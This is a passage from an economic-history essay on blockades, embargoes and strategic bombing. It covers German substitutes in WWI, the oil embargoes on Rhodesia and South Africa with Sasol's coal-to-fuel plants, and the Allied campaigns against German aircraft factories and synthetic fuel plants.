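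Germany had imported 90% of its oil, mainly from the United States. The nearest domestic substitute was benzene, a by-product of turning coal into coke. Firms could not make much more benzene without making more coke, and coal was running short because miners had gone to the army. Germany did not yet have an industrial process for making petrol from coal. It occupied Romania partly for the oil, but British engineers had sabotaged the wells. In mid-October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, reported that his lorries were short of fuel. He expected the air force to be grounded within two months if Romanian petrol stopped arriving.

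Food substitutes were the least successful. Bakers stretched their flour with potato, which left fewer potatoes for other meals, and people drank coffee made from roasted acorns or chicory. Fats were even harder to replace, since Germany had imported 97% of its vegetable fats and oils, and by 1918 the ordinary fat ration was 70 grams a week. When the 1916 potato crop was less than half the size of 1913's, people in the cities lived on swedes through what they called the "turnip winter".

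One attempt to save food backfired. Experts told the government that pigs were competing with people for grain, and by mid-April 1915 farmers had slaughtered nine million of them. This also reduced the supply of manure, which farmers needed more now that nitrates were scarce.

### Moving the loss to the farms

The new nitrogen plants kept the guns supplied, but farms bore much of the loss, as the war took their nitrogen, horses and two-thirds of their male workers. Factories also made fewer goods that farmers wanted, and price controls gave farmers another reason to eat their produce or sell it illegally. Broadberry and Vonyó estimate that total farm output in 1917 and 1918 was 60% of its 1913 level.

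Official rations fell to 1,344 calories a day by autumn 1916 and as low as 1,100 by summer 1917, so people turned to the black market to survive. Deaths per 1,000 German women and girls rose from 14.3 in 1913 to 17.6 in 1917, while the English rate fell from 12.2 to 11.4. The German rate reached 21.6 in 1918, but influenza raised both countries' rates that year. Kramer cites estimates ranging from 478,500 to 800,000 civilian deaths from hunger-related diseases.

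To find out how much of the hunger came from lost imports, Broadberry and Vonyó multiply each source's share of the pre-war food supply by the amount it fell:

| Source of food | Share in 1913 | Fall by 1918 | Food lost, % of 1913 total | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home production | 80% | 40% | 32.0 | 72.4% |
| Imports | 20% | 61% | 12.2 | 27.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.2 | 100% |

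The result depends on the import share in the first column. If imports supplied only 12% of Germany's food, they would account for about 17% of the loss, close to the bottom of Broadberry and Vonyó's range. Some historians put the import share at a third, which would raise imports' share of the loss to 43%.

The 61% is also doubtful because it covers imports of every kind. Grain imports fell much further. Germany had imported about 210,000 tons of wheat a month in 1913, but only 20,000 tons of wheat and rye together in 1916. But if imports had supplied a fifth of the food, even a complete stop would account for just 38% of the loss. Imports would account for more than half only if they had supplied a third of the food and stopped almost completely.

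### The case that the blockade did grave harm

Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, found records of about 590,000 measurements of German schoolchildren taken between 1914 and 1924. Boys in 1918 were 1.8 centimetres shorter than boys in 1914, after adjusting for age, class and region. Children weighed least in 1919, when they were 0.57 kilograms lighter than before the war. In Stuttgart, working-class children lost the most height but recovered first after the war, probably because foreign aid went mainly to the poor.

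These records make it very hard to dismiss the hunger as German propaganda, but they measure the harm and cannot separate its causes. Children stop growing for lack of food whether the blockade or the conscription of farm workers caused the shortage. The recovery does not separate the two causes either, because the blockade ended in 1919, within months of soldiers returning to the farms.

Cox points out in *Hunger games* that the blockade stopped fertiliser as well as food. Germany had also imported about six million tons of animal fodder a year. The blockade therefore caused some of the fall in home production. If missing fertiliser and fodder caused more than about 31% of that fall, the blockade was responsible for over half of the lost food.

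Crop figures suggest that the true share was near or below that threshold. The area under rye fell by 23% during the war, and the 1918 harvest was 34% below that of 1913. For wheat the figures were 32% and 44%, and for potatoes 31% and 44%. Roughly two-thirds of the lost harvest was therefore due to land left unplanted, mostly for lack of men and horses. Poorer yields account for the rest, and lack of fertiliser was only one reason for them. The loss of fodder must have mattered more for meat and milk. A reasonable guess is that the blockade caused between a quarter and a half of the total loss.

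Kramer would give the blockade less weight, arguing that much of what Germans called the blockade was their enemies' refusal to sell to them. Russia had supplied a quarter of Germany's imported wheat, and India most of its rapeseed. The distinction matters for judging the Royal Navy, but a planner would count an enemy's refusal to sell as resource denial too. Kramer's comparison with Russia is stronger evidence for giving the blockade less weight. Russian cities ran short of food despite the country's grain surplus, after the army had taken farm workers and horses and the railways had broken down.

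Both sides can be largely right. Mobilisation was probably the larger cause of the shortage, but it also made the loss of imports more harmful, because city families who had already given up most of their meat and fat had little else to cut.

### Signs that a substitute is coming

British planners could have foreseen the German substitute for saltpetre. Haber and Le Rossignol had described their process for making ammonia in a British chemical journal in January 1913, and BASF's plant at Oppau was in production that September. A working factory is much better evidence than a patent or a laboratory result, because some problems appear only when a process is scaled up. BASF ran into brittle steel only when it tried to build bigger reactors, and it had solved the problem by 1914.

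Planners could also have checked where the raw materials came from. Ammonia needed air, water and coal, none of which a navy could cut off. Benzene came from coal too, but planners could have seen from Germany's coke output that there would never be enough benzene to replace imported oil.

Skilled people were harder to count but just as important. Germany's dye industry employed chemists and engineers who could find a new catalyst or redesign a reactor in months. The Allies knew the principle of the Haber-Bosch process but did not match it during the war, although they had less reason to try while they could buy Chilean nitrate.

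State money was the last sign of substitution to appear. In peacetime, saltpetre was the cheapest source of nitric acid, so an analyst who went by market prices would have dismissed ammonia as uneconomic. With the government willing to pay, Oppau was supplying acid about seven months after Bosch gave his guarantee, and Leuna made its first delivery eleven months after construction began. The loss of saltpetre was therefore most dangerous to Germany in the winter of 1914–15, before the new plants were ready.

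## Embargoing oil to Rhodesia and South Africa

When oil exporters stopped selling to South Africa in the 1970s, it responded much as Germany had to the loss of saltpetre, and built huge plants to make petrol from coal. Neighbouring Rhodesia, which had come under an oil embargo earlier, had no such plants but managed because South Africa and the Portuguese colony of Mozambique let oil through.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a landlocked British colony whose small white minority controlled the government. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, ruled out an invasion and imposed sanctions, including an oil embargo from December. In January 1966 he said the sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months".

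Wilson had some grounds for optimism, since exports, dominated by tobacco, made up about 40% of Rhodesia's national income. But Mobley (2002) recounts in *The Beira Patrol* that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had advised in October 1965 that even a full trade embargo would not cripple the economy by itself. Wilson had also threatened sanctions in advance, which gave Smith's officials time to study how to survive them.

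### A patrol off one port

Rhodesia's cheapest oil came by pipeline from the Mozambican port of Beira to the country's only refinery, at Umtali. The embargo stopped this supply, and the refinery closed around the start of 1966. To keep tankers from reviving the route, the Royal Navy stationed a frigate off Beira in March. At first the Navy had no right to stop foreign ships without their governments' consent, and in April a Greek-flagged tanker sailed past a British warship into port. Four days later the UN Security Council authorised Britain alone to use force against tankers bringing Rhodesian oil to Beira.

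The patrol lasted until Mozambique became independent in June 1975. In January 1975 a defence minister told Parliament it was "completely effective" at keeping oil bound for Rhodesia out of Beira (Hansard, 1975). But by September 1966 Rhodesia was already receiving 220,000 gallons of oil a day by other routes, more than the 200,000 it needed under strict rationing. Lorries brought some from South Africa. Tankers unloaded at Mozambique's other large port, Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), and trains took the oil inland. An MP later suggested in Parliament that the patrol had brought Lourenço Marques extra business (Hansard, 1971).

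Closing one route costs the adversary only the difference between that route and the next cheapest. By one estimate, the patrol cost Britain £100 million, or roughly £11 million a year. To cost Rhodesia as much, the detour would have had to add about $13 to the price of each barrel at the rationed rate of consumption, when crude oil sold for about $2 a barrel in the 1960s. Britain would have spent some of the £100 million running the frigates elsewhere anyway, but the patrol still cost it far more than it cost Rhodesia.

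### Why the other routes stayed open

The Ministry of Defence calculated that blockading both Mozambican ports would take six or seven frigates on station and about twice that number in all. Oil could still have reached Rhodesia through South Africa. Closing South Africa's ports as well would have taken seven aircraft carriers and at least 60 frigates. British governments were also unwilling to risk an economic confrontation with South Africa, where British companies had large investments.

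Ministers considered rationing the oil that entered Lourenço Marques, much as Britain had rationed neutral countries' imports in 1916. The port also supplied Botswana, Swaziland and the Transvaal, South Africa's industrial heartland, so officials would have had to estimate what those places needed and turn away the rest. Rhodesia used little oil compared with South Africa. The foreign secretary, David Owen, suggested in a speech (Hansard, 1978) that South Africa could supply Rhodesia from its reserves and the oil it made from coal, which came to about 4% of its own consumption. A quota set only a few per cent too high could therefore have let through most of what Rhodesia needed. Ministers judged the scheme impossible to administer.

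The patrol continued because stopping it would have looked like accepting Smith's declaration of independence. The navy wanted to be rid of it, and one ministry paper included a request for ways of "getting shot of the commitment".

### What the oil companies did

British companies were among Rhodesia's oil suppliers. In 1977 the British government asked the barrister Thomas Bingham to investigate, and his 1978 report, which Mlambo summarises in *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, described how they had supplied the oil. From December 1966 Shell Mozambique, a London-registered company that Shell and BP owned jointly, sold oil to a South African firm called Freight Services, which sold it to GENTA, the Rhodesian government's buying agency.

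In January 1968 Shell and BP replaced these sales with a swap. The French company Total supplied the Rhodesian customers, and Shell and BP gave Total an equal quantity of oil. British ministers could then say that no British oil was reaching Rhodesia, although Rhodesia received as much as before. George Thomson, the minister responsible, heard about the arrangement at meetings with the companies in 1968 and 1969. The swap lapsed in 1971 and direct supply resumed. According to Bingham, the companies' London offices did not find out about this until 1974, and did not then tell the government.

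Mlambo reports that Shell and BP supplied about two million tons in all, nearly 20% of Rhodesia's needs. That share looks too low, because the 1966 ration works out to only about 270,000 tons a year.

Owen told Parliament that a British withdrawal would have made little difference, and he was probably right. In 1970 the American company Esso had offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. A joint effort by the British, French and American governments to control their oil companies would have been more promising and much cheaper than the patrol. Even that might have failed, since South Africa could have passed on some of its own oil.

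### South Africa after the loss of Iran

South Africa had no oilfields, and its government began preparing for an embargo in the 1960s. In 1964 it set up the Strategic Fuel Fund to buy cheap crude for a stockpile, much of which it kept in disused coal mines. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, imposed a voluntary ban in 1973, but Iran under the Shah kept selling and became South Africa's main supplier. Iran stopped selling after its 1979 revolution. The Security Council never imposed a binding oil embargo on South Africa, so enforcement depended on the exporting countries and on publicity.

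Much of the publicity came from the Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch group founded by anti-apartheid campaigners to trace tankers bound for South Africa. The trade was very profitable. *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions* (Koch, 1995) reports the Bureau's finding that one broker earned $7.5 million a month from a deal in 1980. Some suppliers were criminals. In December 1979 the tanker *Salem* arrived at Durban under a false name and unloaded oil stolen from Shell. The crew then sank the ship off West Africa to hide the theft.

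Because the purchases were secret, outsiders could not easily tell whether the state was being cheated. In 1984, the leader of the opposition alleged that the Strategic Fuel Fund had paid suppliers 310 million rand more than agreed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. oil buyers spent too much*.

The premium later fell. An official inquiry for South Africa's parliament, *The Purchase of Egyptian Crude Oil and the Related Payments to Interstate*, describes a 1988 contract for 20,000 barrels of Egyptian oil a day. The middleman received 30 cents a barrel and a fee of up to 10 cents, together about 3% of the oil's price. World prices had collapsed in 1986, and exporters with surplus oil were less selective about buyers. The embargo's effectiveness, like that of the price cap on Russian oil, depended heavily on market conditions.

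### Two ways to make petrol from coal

Coal has too little hydrogen to be a liquid fuel. It contains less than one hydrogen atom per carbon atom, while petrol has about two. Chemists have two main ways to raise this ratio.

In direct hydrogenation, which provided most of Germany's synthetic fuel in the Second World War, workers grind coal and mix it with heavy oil to make a paste. They heat this with hydrogen to about 450°C, at no less than 200 times normal air pressure. The heat breaks coal's large molecules apart, and a catalyst helps hydrogen attach to the broken ends before they can rejoin. The result is a heavy liquid, which a second treatment with hydrogen turns into petrol.

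Fischer-Tropsch synthesis, named after two German chemists, takes the coal apart completely and builds new molecules. Steam and oxygen first turn the hot coal into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen:

C + H₂O → CO + H₂

The plant removes sulphur, which would ruin the catalyst, and uses more steam to convert some of the carbon monoxide into extra hydrogen and carbon dioxide. It then passes the gas over iron or cobalt at roughly 200–350°C, where carbon atoms join into chains. For octane, one of the components of petrol, the overall reaction is:

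8CO + 17H₂ → C₈H₁₈ + 8H₂O

The hydrocarbon chains range in length from methane gas through petrol and diesel to solid wax. This route needs much lower pressures than hydrogenation and can use low-grade coal, which South Africa had in abundance. But it wastes a lot of coal, since much of the carbon leaves as carbon dioxide.

### Sasol's plants

A South African mining company, Anglovaal, acquired rights to the Fischer-Tropsch process in 1936 but could not raise the money for a plant. The state founded Sasol in 1950 to build one. *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'* (Sparks, 2016) shows that the project came before the embargoes. Its supporters also wanted to reduce the country's reliance on gold mining.

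| Plant | Decision to build | In production | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasol 1, Sasolburg | 1950 | 1954 | 4% of the country's oil consumption in 1978 |
| Sasol 2, Secunda | After the oil shock of 1973 | By 1982 | 50,000 barrels a day |
| Sasol 3, Secunda | After the Iranian revolution of 1979 | By 1982 | 50,000 barrels a day |

The first plant had severe technical problems until the end of the 1950s, and the government shelved plans to expand in 1960 because imported oil was cheap. But the plant gave Sasol two decades of experience before the emergency, and in 1979 the state could order an exact copy of a plant it was already building.

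The two Secunda plants cost nearly 6 billion rand, or roughly $7 billion. With them, Sasol supplied about 30% of South Africa's petrol. The foreign oil companies agreed to mothball 30% of their refining capacity to make room for it, in return for compensation. Concentrating so much production at two sites exposed it to attack, and guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC) bombed both in June 1980.

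### The yearly cost and who paid it

President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that South Africa had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have, an average of nearly 2 billion rand a year. Campaigners for the embargo estimated the recurring cost in 1984 at $1.99 billion, more than the military budget.

These totals may not subtract the cost of the imports that Sasol replaced. At $28 a barrel, 100,000 barrels a day would have cost about $1 billion a year to buy abroad. At $14, roughly the price after the collapse of 1986, it would have cost half as much, so the Secunda plants became a much heavier burden just as the premium on secret purchases was shrinking. A net cost of $1–2 billion a year, or 1–3% of national output, seems a reasonable estimate for the early 1980s. South Africa could afford that for a long time, though it was a serious drain on a slow-growing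 economy.

Motorists paid much of the cost of the embargo through fuel levies, which funded Sasol's plants and the premiums paid to oil traders. Some white South Africans gained by buying Sasol shares from 1979, which gave them a stake in a company with guaranteed state support, or by buying assets cheaply when foreign firms left.

African workers bore a large part of the cost in both countries, according to a study by Gardner and Mariotti that Broadberry and Harrison summarise. These workers could not vote the government out, and employers could hold down their wages. Sasol's early finances depended on cheap coal dug by badly paid black miners, an advantage that faded in the 1970s as mining wages rose.

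### What ended minority rule

Sanctions hurt Rhodesia at first. Verfassungsblog's *Do Sanctions Work* (2024) quotes the country's attorney general as saying that exports fell from £165 million in 1965 to £100 million in 1967. But trade recovered as firms learned to disguise the origin of their goods, and Mlambo finds that the economy thrived until 1974.

The war then became much harder for Smith's government. Independent Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia in March 1976, leaving South Africa as the only practical route for oil. South Africa had done more than any other country to defeat the embargo, but it now wanted a settlement, and that year it slowed deliveries of fuel and ammunition. In September Smith accepted the principle of majority rule. The fuel slowdown was probably the most effective use of oil against Rhodesia in the period.

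Smith then tried to settle on his own terms, and the fighting grew worse. By November 1978, nearly 4,000 people had died inside Rhodesia that year, and about half the country was under martial law. The war was the main reason white rule ended in the 1979 settlement. Sanctions had made the war more expensive to fight and denied Smith's government recognition.

An uprising began in South Africa's black townships in 1984. The following year, foreign banks alarmed by the unrest refused to renew their short-term loans. The government had to suspend repayments on about $14 billion of debt, and the country then had to export more than it imported to pay its creditors. It could replace some of its oil with coal, but it had no comparable substitute for foreign credit. The banks acted mostly out of fear for their money, so their withdrawal was only partly a sanction. The government released Nelson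 Mandela in 1990 and held democratic elections in 1994. The oil embargo added to the pressure by costing the country money, but the revolt and the loss of credit almost certainly mattered more.

### How often coercive sanctions work

Cases like these explain why scholars studying the same history disagree so widely about how often sanctions succeed. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and three co-authors, finds success in about a third of 174 cases. They give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the adversary met the demand and the other for how much sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both.

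Robert Pape applied a stricter test in 1997. The adversary had to concede a significant part of the demand after the threat or use of sanctions, and there had to be no more credible explanation for the concession. An earlier edition of the survey had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted five of them:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The adversary never conceded | 8 |
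| A trade dispute, not a case of sanctions | 6 |
| Too unclear to judge | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

The success rate therefore drops from 35% to 4%. About half of the difference comes from the 18 cases involving force. Counting those as successes again would raise the rate to 20%.

Rhodesia could be classed as either a success or a failure for sanctions. A researcher might score the outcome 4, because majority rule came, and the contribution of sanctions 3, which multiply to 12, a clear success. Lowering the contribution to 2 would bring the product to 8, a failure. Rhodesia fails Pape's test with either score, because the guerrilla war is a more credible explanation for majority rule.

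Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that they had never claimed sanctions worked alone. That is a fair answer to Pape, but it also means that their figure of a third is weak evidence of what sanctions can do without other pressure. Harrison suspects that the hope of achieving foreign policy goals by sanctions without war "might be an illusion". Pape's figure has the opposite weakness, since he gives sanctions no credit for shortening a war or making a settlement more attractive. A government deciding whether to add an embargo to an existing conflict needs to know how much the embargo would raise the chance of success, and neither count measures that.

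## Keeping damage ahead of repair: German factories and oil plants

An embargo could not stop South Africa's coal-to-petrol plants once Sasol had built them. Germany relied on similar plants in the Second World War, which Allied bombers could reach. German workers usually began repairing a bombed plant within days, so a single raid seldom reduced output for long. To hold production down, the Allies had to do damage faster than the Germans could repair it. They managed this with synthetic fuel plants but not with aircraft factories.

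### Damage and repair as rates

When bombers attack a plant regularly, its output settles around the level where:

capacity lost per raid × raids per month = capacity repaired per month

The Leuna plant in central Germany had made ammonia for BASF since 1917, and by 1944 it was also the country's largest synthetic fuel plant. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) records that Leuna restarted on 3 June 1944 after a raid on 28 May, and reached 75% of capacity in early July. Its workers were therefore restoring about 70% of capacity a month.

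Suppose every raid shuts such a plant completely. With one raid a month, output climbs from zero to 70% before the bombers return, and averages 35%. With two raids a month, it climbs only to 35% and averages about 18%. The equation holds in both cases, because the month's losses total 70%, the same amount that a month's repairs restore.

Repair can also slow down. That autumn, Leuna took from 14 October to 20 November to reach 28% of capacity, or about 23% of capacity a month. The table shows average output at both repair speeds.

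| Raids | Average output, repairing 70% a month | Average output, repairing 23% a month |
|---|---|---|
| One every two months | 64% | 23% |
| One a month | 35% | 12% |
| Two a month | 18% | 6% |
| Four a month | 9% | 3% |

Raids that only damage a plant achieve much less. If a monthly raid destroys 20% of a factory's machines and the workers repair at the faster speed, the factory is back at full capacity within nine days and loses only about 3% of its output for the month.

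### Scattering the aircraft industry

American bombers began a sustained attack on German aircraft factories in the summer of 1943. Monthly deliveries of the Messerschmitt 109, the standard German fighter, fell from 725 in July to 357 in December, although bad weather also delayed the flights in which the air force accepted new aircraft. In the last week of February 1944, the Americans dropped another 3,636 tons of bombs on the industry. But total output then rose from 1,323 aircraft in February to 3,538 in September, according to Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2007).

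One reason was spare capacity. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) found that most plants had worked a single shift before 1944. In theory, if the Allies had destroyed half of them, the other half could have made as many aircraft by working two shifts. The raids also fell mainly on airframe plants, which used few machine tools. The survey concluded that engine works would have been better targets.

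A new emergency body, the Fighter Staff, took over aircraft production in February 1944 and claimed credit for the recovery. Tooze is sceptical, because even a simple fighter took six months to build, so much of the increase up to July must have come from earlier measures, including the 560,000 workers the Air Ministry had obtained for the industry. Many workers were prisoners. By the summer of 1944, SS subcontractors using concentration camp labour accounted for an estimated 35% of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory. At least 20,000 people died at one of the camps involved, Flossenbürg, and its satellites.

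In February 1944 the government also ordered the whole industry to disperse. The Air Ministry had completed a plan for this in 1942, but industrialists opposed it as inefficient and the High Command thought it too defensive. Officials planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 by the end of the war.

Dispersal reduced the loss per raid. If 300 equal plants share the work, shutting one stops only 1/300 of production, as long as another plant makes the same parts. The Germans therefore tried to have several sources for every part.

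Small plants were also harder to find. Messerschmitt hid some in forests, in wooden sheds with green roofs, and the Allies never discovered exactly where any of them were. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but the German air force received 39,807.

Harrison reports German estimates that dispersal alone kept Germany from building as many as half the Messerschmitt fighters it could otherwise have built between mid-1943 and early 1944. Like the scattered bearing plants, the small aircraft plants lost economies of scale, relied more on the railways and had to hold larger stocks. They also needed more sets of tools and, by one industry leader's estimate, 20% more workers for jobs such as transport and inspection.

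Moving underground was more expensive still. Messerschmitt gave the Americans figures for two of its sites:

| | Forest factory, Gauting | Underground plant, Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor area | 60,000 square feet | 27,000 of a planned 45,000 square feet |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | None |

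Each usable square foot underground cost about 13 times as much as one in the forest. Daimler-Benz put engine machinery into a gypsum mine, where damp harmed the tools and raids on local power stations repeatedly cut the electricity. Its managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless without its own power, water, forge and foundry.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a quarter of what it could otherwise have built. It attributed half of the loss to the destruction of plants and half to the dispersal of production. It also judged that Germany would have lost at least as many aircraft without dispersal, so the policy may have saved none overall. The total is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of what the industry would have produced without the bombing.

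### Lost output and the pause of 1943

British bombers mostly attacked whole towns, and much of the industry on the edges survived. The American survey estimated that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians. The British survey compared heavily bombed towns with others that had largely escaped, and estimated the loss at 13.7% of total output and 6% of war output.

The comparison used monthly figures for each branch of industry from April 1943 to June 1944. Output grew in both groups of towns, so the percentages measure lost growth. The gap in war output narrowed over the period, which the survey took as a sign that officials were getting better at shifting the loss to civilian industry.

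The gap between bombed and safe towns overstates Germany's loss if officials moved orders from bombed towns to safe ones, because the safe towns gained some of what the bombed ones lost. It understates the loss if safe towns ran short of parts made in bombed ones. Harrison notes that the details of the calculation remain unpublished, so nobody can check how large either error was. The figures also stop before the heaviest bombing began.

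The pause in arms production is the best evidence that bombing had a larger effect for a time. The German index of arms output, set at 100 for early 1942, had reached about 230 by the summer of 1943 and was still there in February 1944, then rose to 330 by July. The British survey estimated what each branch could have produced and found that actual output first fell short of these estimates in the third quarter of 1943.

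Tooze attributes this to the Battle of the Ruhr, a British offensive from March to July 1943 against a dozen industrial towns and the region's dams. According to HistoryNet, Germany faced a steel shortfall of 400,000 tons a month. Factories elsewhere then ran short of steel parts, which Tooze calls a "subcomponents crisis".

In Harrison's summary, the historian Phillips O'Brien focuses on aircraft production instead. Bombing had destroyed the main aluminium processing plant at Ludwigshafen, far from the Ruhr, and manufacturers were losing output as they dispersed production.

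Tooze's own figures partly support O'Brien. Aircraft accounted for two-thirds of the increase in the index between February and July 1944, so a slowdown in aircraft could plausibly have caused much of the earlier pause. But a steel shortage would mainly have held back tanks, guns and shells, and other branches did not grow enough to make up for the slowdown in aircraft. The two explanations probably account for different parts of the index, and in both, bombing caused the pause.

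The Ruhr also had a chance to recover. Even at the height of the offensive, no more than half of the British raids went there, and from late July the bombers moved on to Hamburg and later Berlin. If Tooze is right about the steel, leaving the Ruhr was a serious mistake.

### Guns and radar kept at home

Bombing also cost Germany the resources that it spent on air defence, whether or not the bombs did lasting damage. *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces Albert Speer's figures for 1944 from his interrogation in July 1945:

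- About 30% of the guns that Germany made were anti-aircraft guns.
- About 20% of its heavier ammunition was anti-aircraft shells.
- Between 50% and 55% of the electrical industry's arms capacity went into radar and signals equipment for defence against bombers.
- A third of the optical industry made sights and other equipment for anti-aircraft guns.

Speer said that the army was short of radios and of equipment for locating enemy artillery by sound, and that the anti-aircraft guns could have been used against tanks. He estimated that 1 to 1.5 million people worked on air-raid precautions and repairing bomb damage. The American survey reached similar figures, so this estimate is more credible than his guesses about what bombing might have achieved.

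Germany also shifted production toward fighters, which made up a quarter of the military aircraft it built in 1939–40 and more than half of those it built after 1941. From September 1943 it had more aircraft in the west and over Germany than on the Eastern Front. Drawing German forces away from that front was an explicit aim of the Allied offensive in 1942 and 1943, and Stalin accepted it as a form of help.

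It is less clear whether this was worth the Allied losses. Each side lost around 40,000 aircraft, but the Allies lost more aircrew, and their aircraft were more expensive. The economist Jurgen Brauer and the historian Hubert van Tuyll argue that if diversion had been the aim, the Allies would have built fewer vulnerable bombers and more long-range fighters. Harrison thinks this is a fair objection. The Allies could sustain these losses because their economies were much larger, and an attacker without that advantage might have exhausted its resources first.

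### Why the oil campaign waited until May 1944

Destroying synthetic fuel plants required accurate daylight bombing, but in 1943 German fighters inflicted losses too heavy to sustain on deep daylight raids. The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that could carry enough fuel to escort bombers far into Germany, arrived that December. Early in 1944, commanders also changed the escorts' first duty from protecting the bombers to seeking out and engaging German fighters.

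The February raids on aircraft factories therefore hurt Germany more through losses in air combat than through damage to the factories. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, lost a third of its fighters in February and more than half in March. Over the first five months of 1944, the number of its fighter pilots killed or disabled equalled its entire fighter pilot force. Germany could replace aircraft much faster than it could train new pilots.

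From the spring, the bombers could return to the same target as often as the weather allowed. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that the bomber force was large enough to attack oil several months before it did so. But commanders gave priority to the coming invasion of France. The bombers made preliminary attacks on oil plants on 12 and 28 May and began the main campaign after the landings of 6 June.

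The American survey later judged that the Allies should have attacked oil sooner and more often. An earlier start would have caused the fuel shortage sooner, but it would also have diverted bombers from the railways and bridges of northern France. Speer called the damage to those railways decisive in the battle for Normandy, so the delay was easier to justify than it looks from the oil figures alone.

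### Plants that could not scatter

Thirteen synthetic fuel plants and, to a small extent, three newer ones made all of Germany's aviation petrol. *German Oil Production*, written by investigators who examined papers from an office at Leuna after the war, describes the contribution of the hydrogenation plants as overwhelming. These plants turned coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen under pressure.

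Speer told his interrogators that chemical plants were harder to restore than engineering works, which could start again with whatever machine tools had survived and add the rest later. A chemical plant could produce nothing until workers had restored at least one complete line, from the first stage to the last, so one well-placed bomb could also stop undamaged equipment. For the same reason, a fuel plant was hard to split up and move to 20 villages.

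The government appointed Edmund Geilenberg to direct the repairs, with first claim on men and materials. He used up to 350,000 workers for repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. The underground and dispersal programmes were unfinished when the war ended, but the repair crews brought bombed plants back into partial production remarkably fast. At Leuna they had to do so again and again:

| Raids on Leuna | Production restarted | Highest recorded output before the next major raid |
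|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | After about 10 days | Partial operation |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75% of capacity in early July |
| 7 July | 9 July | 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | After three days | 35% on 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July, and five more by 7 October | 14 October | 28% on 20 November |
| Six heavy raids in November and December | Not recorded | 15% in January 1945 |

Bombers attacked Leuna 22 times in about a year. At that rate, roughly two raids a month, the rate model gives an average output of 18% if the plant repairs quickly and 6% if it repairs slowly. The actual average was 9%, which fits a plant whose repairs slowed as the campaign went on. The check is rough because the raids came in clusters and bad weather spoiled many of the later ones.

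Speer attributed the slower repairs to repeated attacks, which had weakened the gas and water mains, so that by the end of the war the same weight of bombs stopped a plant for longer. The Allies had also learned to time their raids just before or just after a plant restarted.

Harrison writes that repeated bombing could have prevented the plants from recovering "but was not undertaken". This is a fair criticism of the start of the campaign, when nobody bombed Leuna for nearly six weeks after 28 May and it recovered to three-quarters of capacity. The record at Leuna contradicts the claim for the later months.

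Allied bombers made 6,552 flights and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs to keep output down at the Leuna oil plant. Leuna had a thick smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, and aircrews considered it the most dangerous target of the air war. CIOS, an Allied body that inspected German industry, put the plant's peak output at 600,000 tons of liquid fuel a year, of which 40% was the base for aviation petrol. At an average of 9% of that peak, Leuna would have produced about 4,500 tons a month instead of 50,000.

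The Allies made 651 attacks and dropped 208,566 tons of bombs over the whole oil campaign, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. Only about 15% of the bombs hit their targets.

### When the fuel ran short

The synthetic plants made 175,000 tons of aviation petrol in April 1944, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. The Luftwaffe needed 160,000 to 180,000 tons a month, so in July it would have had to draw about 140,000 tons from its stocks to fly as much as it wanted.

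Since May, German forces had been using more oil than the country produced, and within six months the stocks were practically gone. To save fuel, the Luftwaffe cut back pilot training, which it had already shortened, and in August it reduced the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. These measures left more petrol for combat but resulted in worse pilots and less thoroughly tested aircraft.

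From September the Luftwaffe received 30,000 tons of fuel a month, less than a fifth of what it needed. Even when a damaged plant restarted, it often could not make aviation petrol, because the equipment for converting ordinary petrol took longer to repair. Aircraft deliveries were near their peak, but there was little fuel to fly them. The shortage also meant that fewer fighters could oppose the next raid.

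The army ran short of fuel later. It could use petrol and diesel made from crude oil, and Speer said that Germany kept making about 60,000 tons of each a month until the end of the war. But by August Soviet troops had occupied Romania, previously an important source of crude, and the army also struggled to get fuel to the front.

When Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December 1944, it did not have enough fuel for the offensive and counted on capturing Allied stocks. It failed to do so, and many tank units ran out of petrol. Early in 1945 the Germans massed tanks (1,200 according to the American survey, about 1,500 according to Speer) against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov, on the Vistula. Most could hardly move for lack of fuel, and Soviet forces overran them.

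The raids also cut the supply of explosives. The synthetic fuel plants were Germany's main source of fixed nitrogen, and output fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to 20,000 by the end of the year. As in the First World War, officials protected the munitions makers by taking nitrogen from farmers. Farms had received 54% of the supply in 1943–44, and the plan for the next year reduced their share to 25% and then to nothing. Once there was no more nitrogen to take from farms, munitions factories began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only at bombers attacking the site they protected, and only when they were sure of hitting them.

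### Why fuel was harder to replace than bearings

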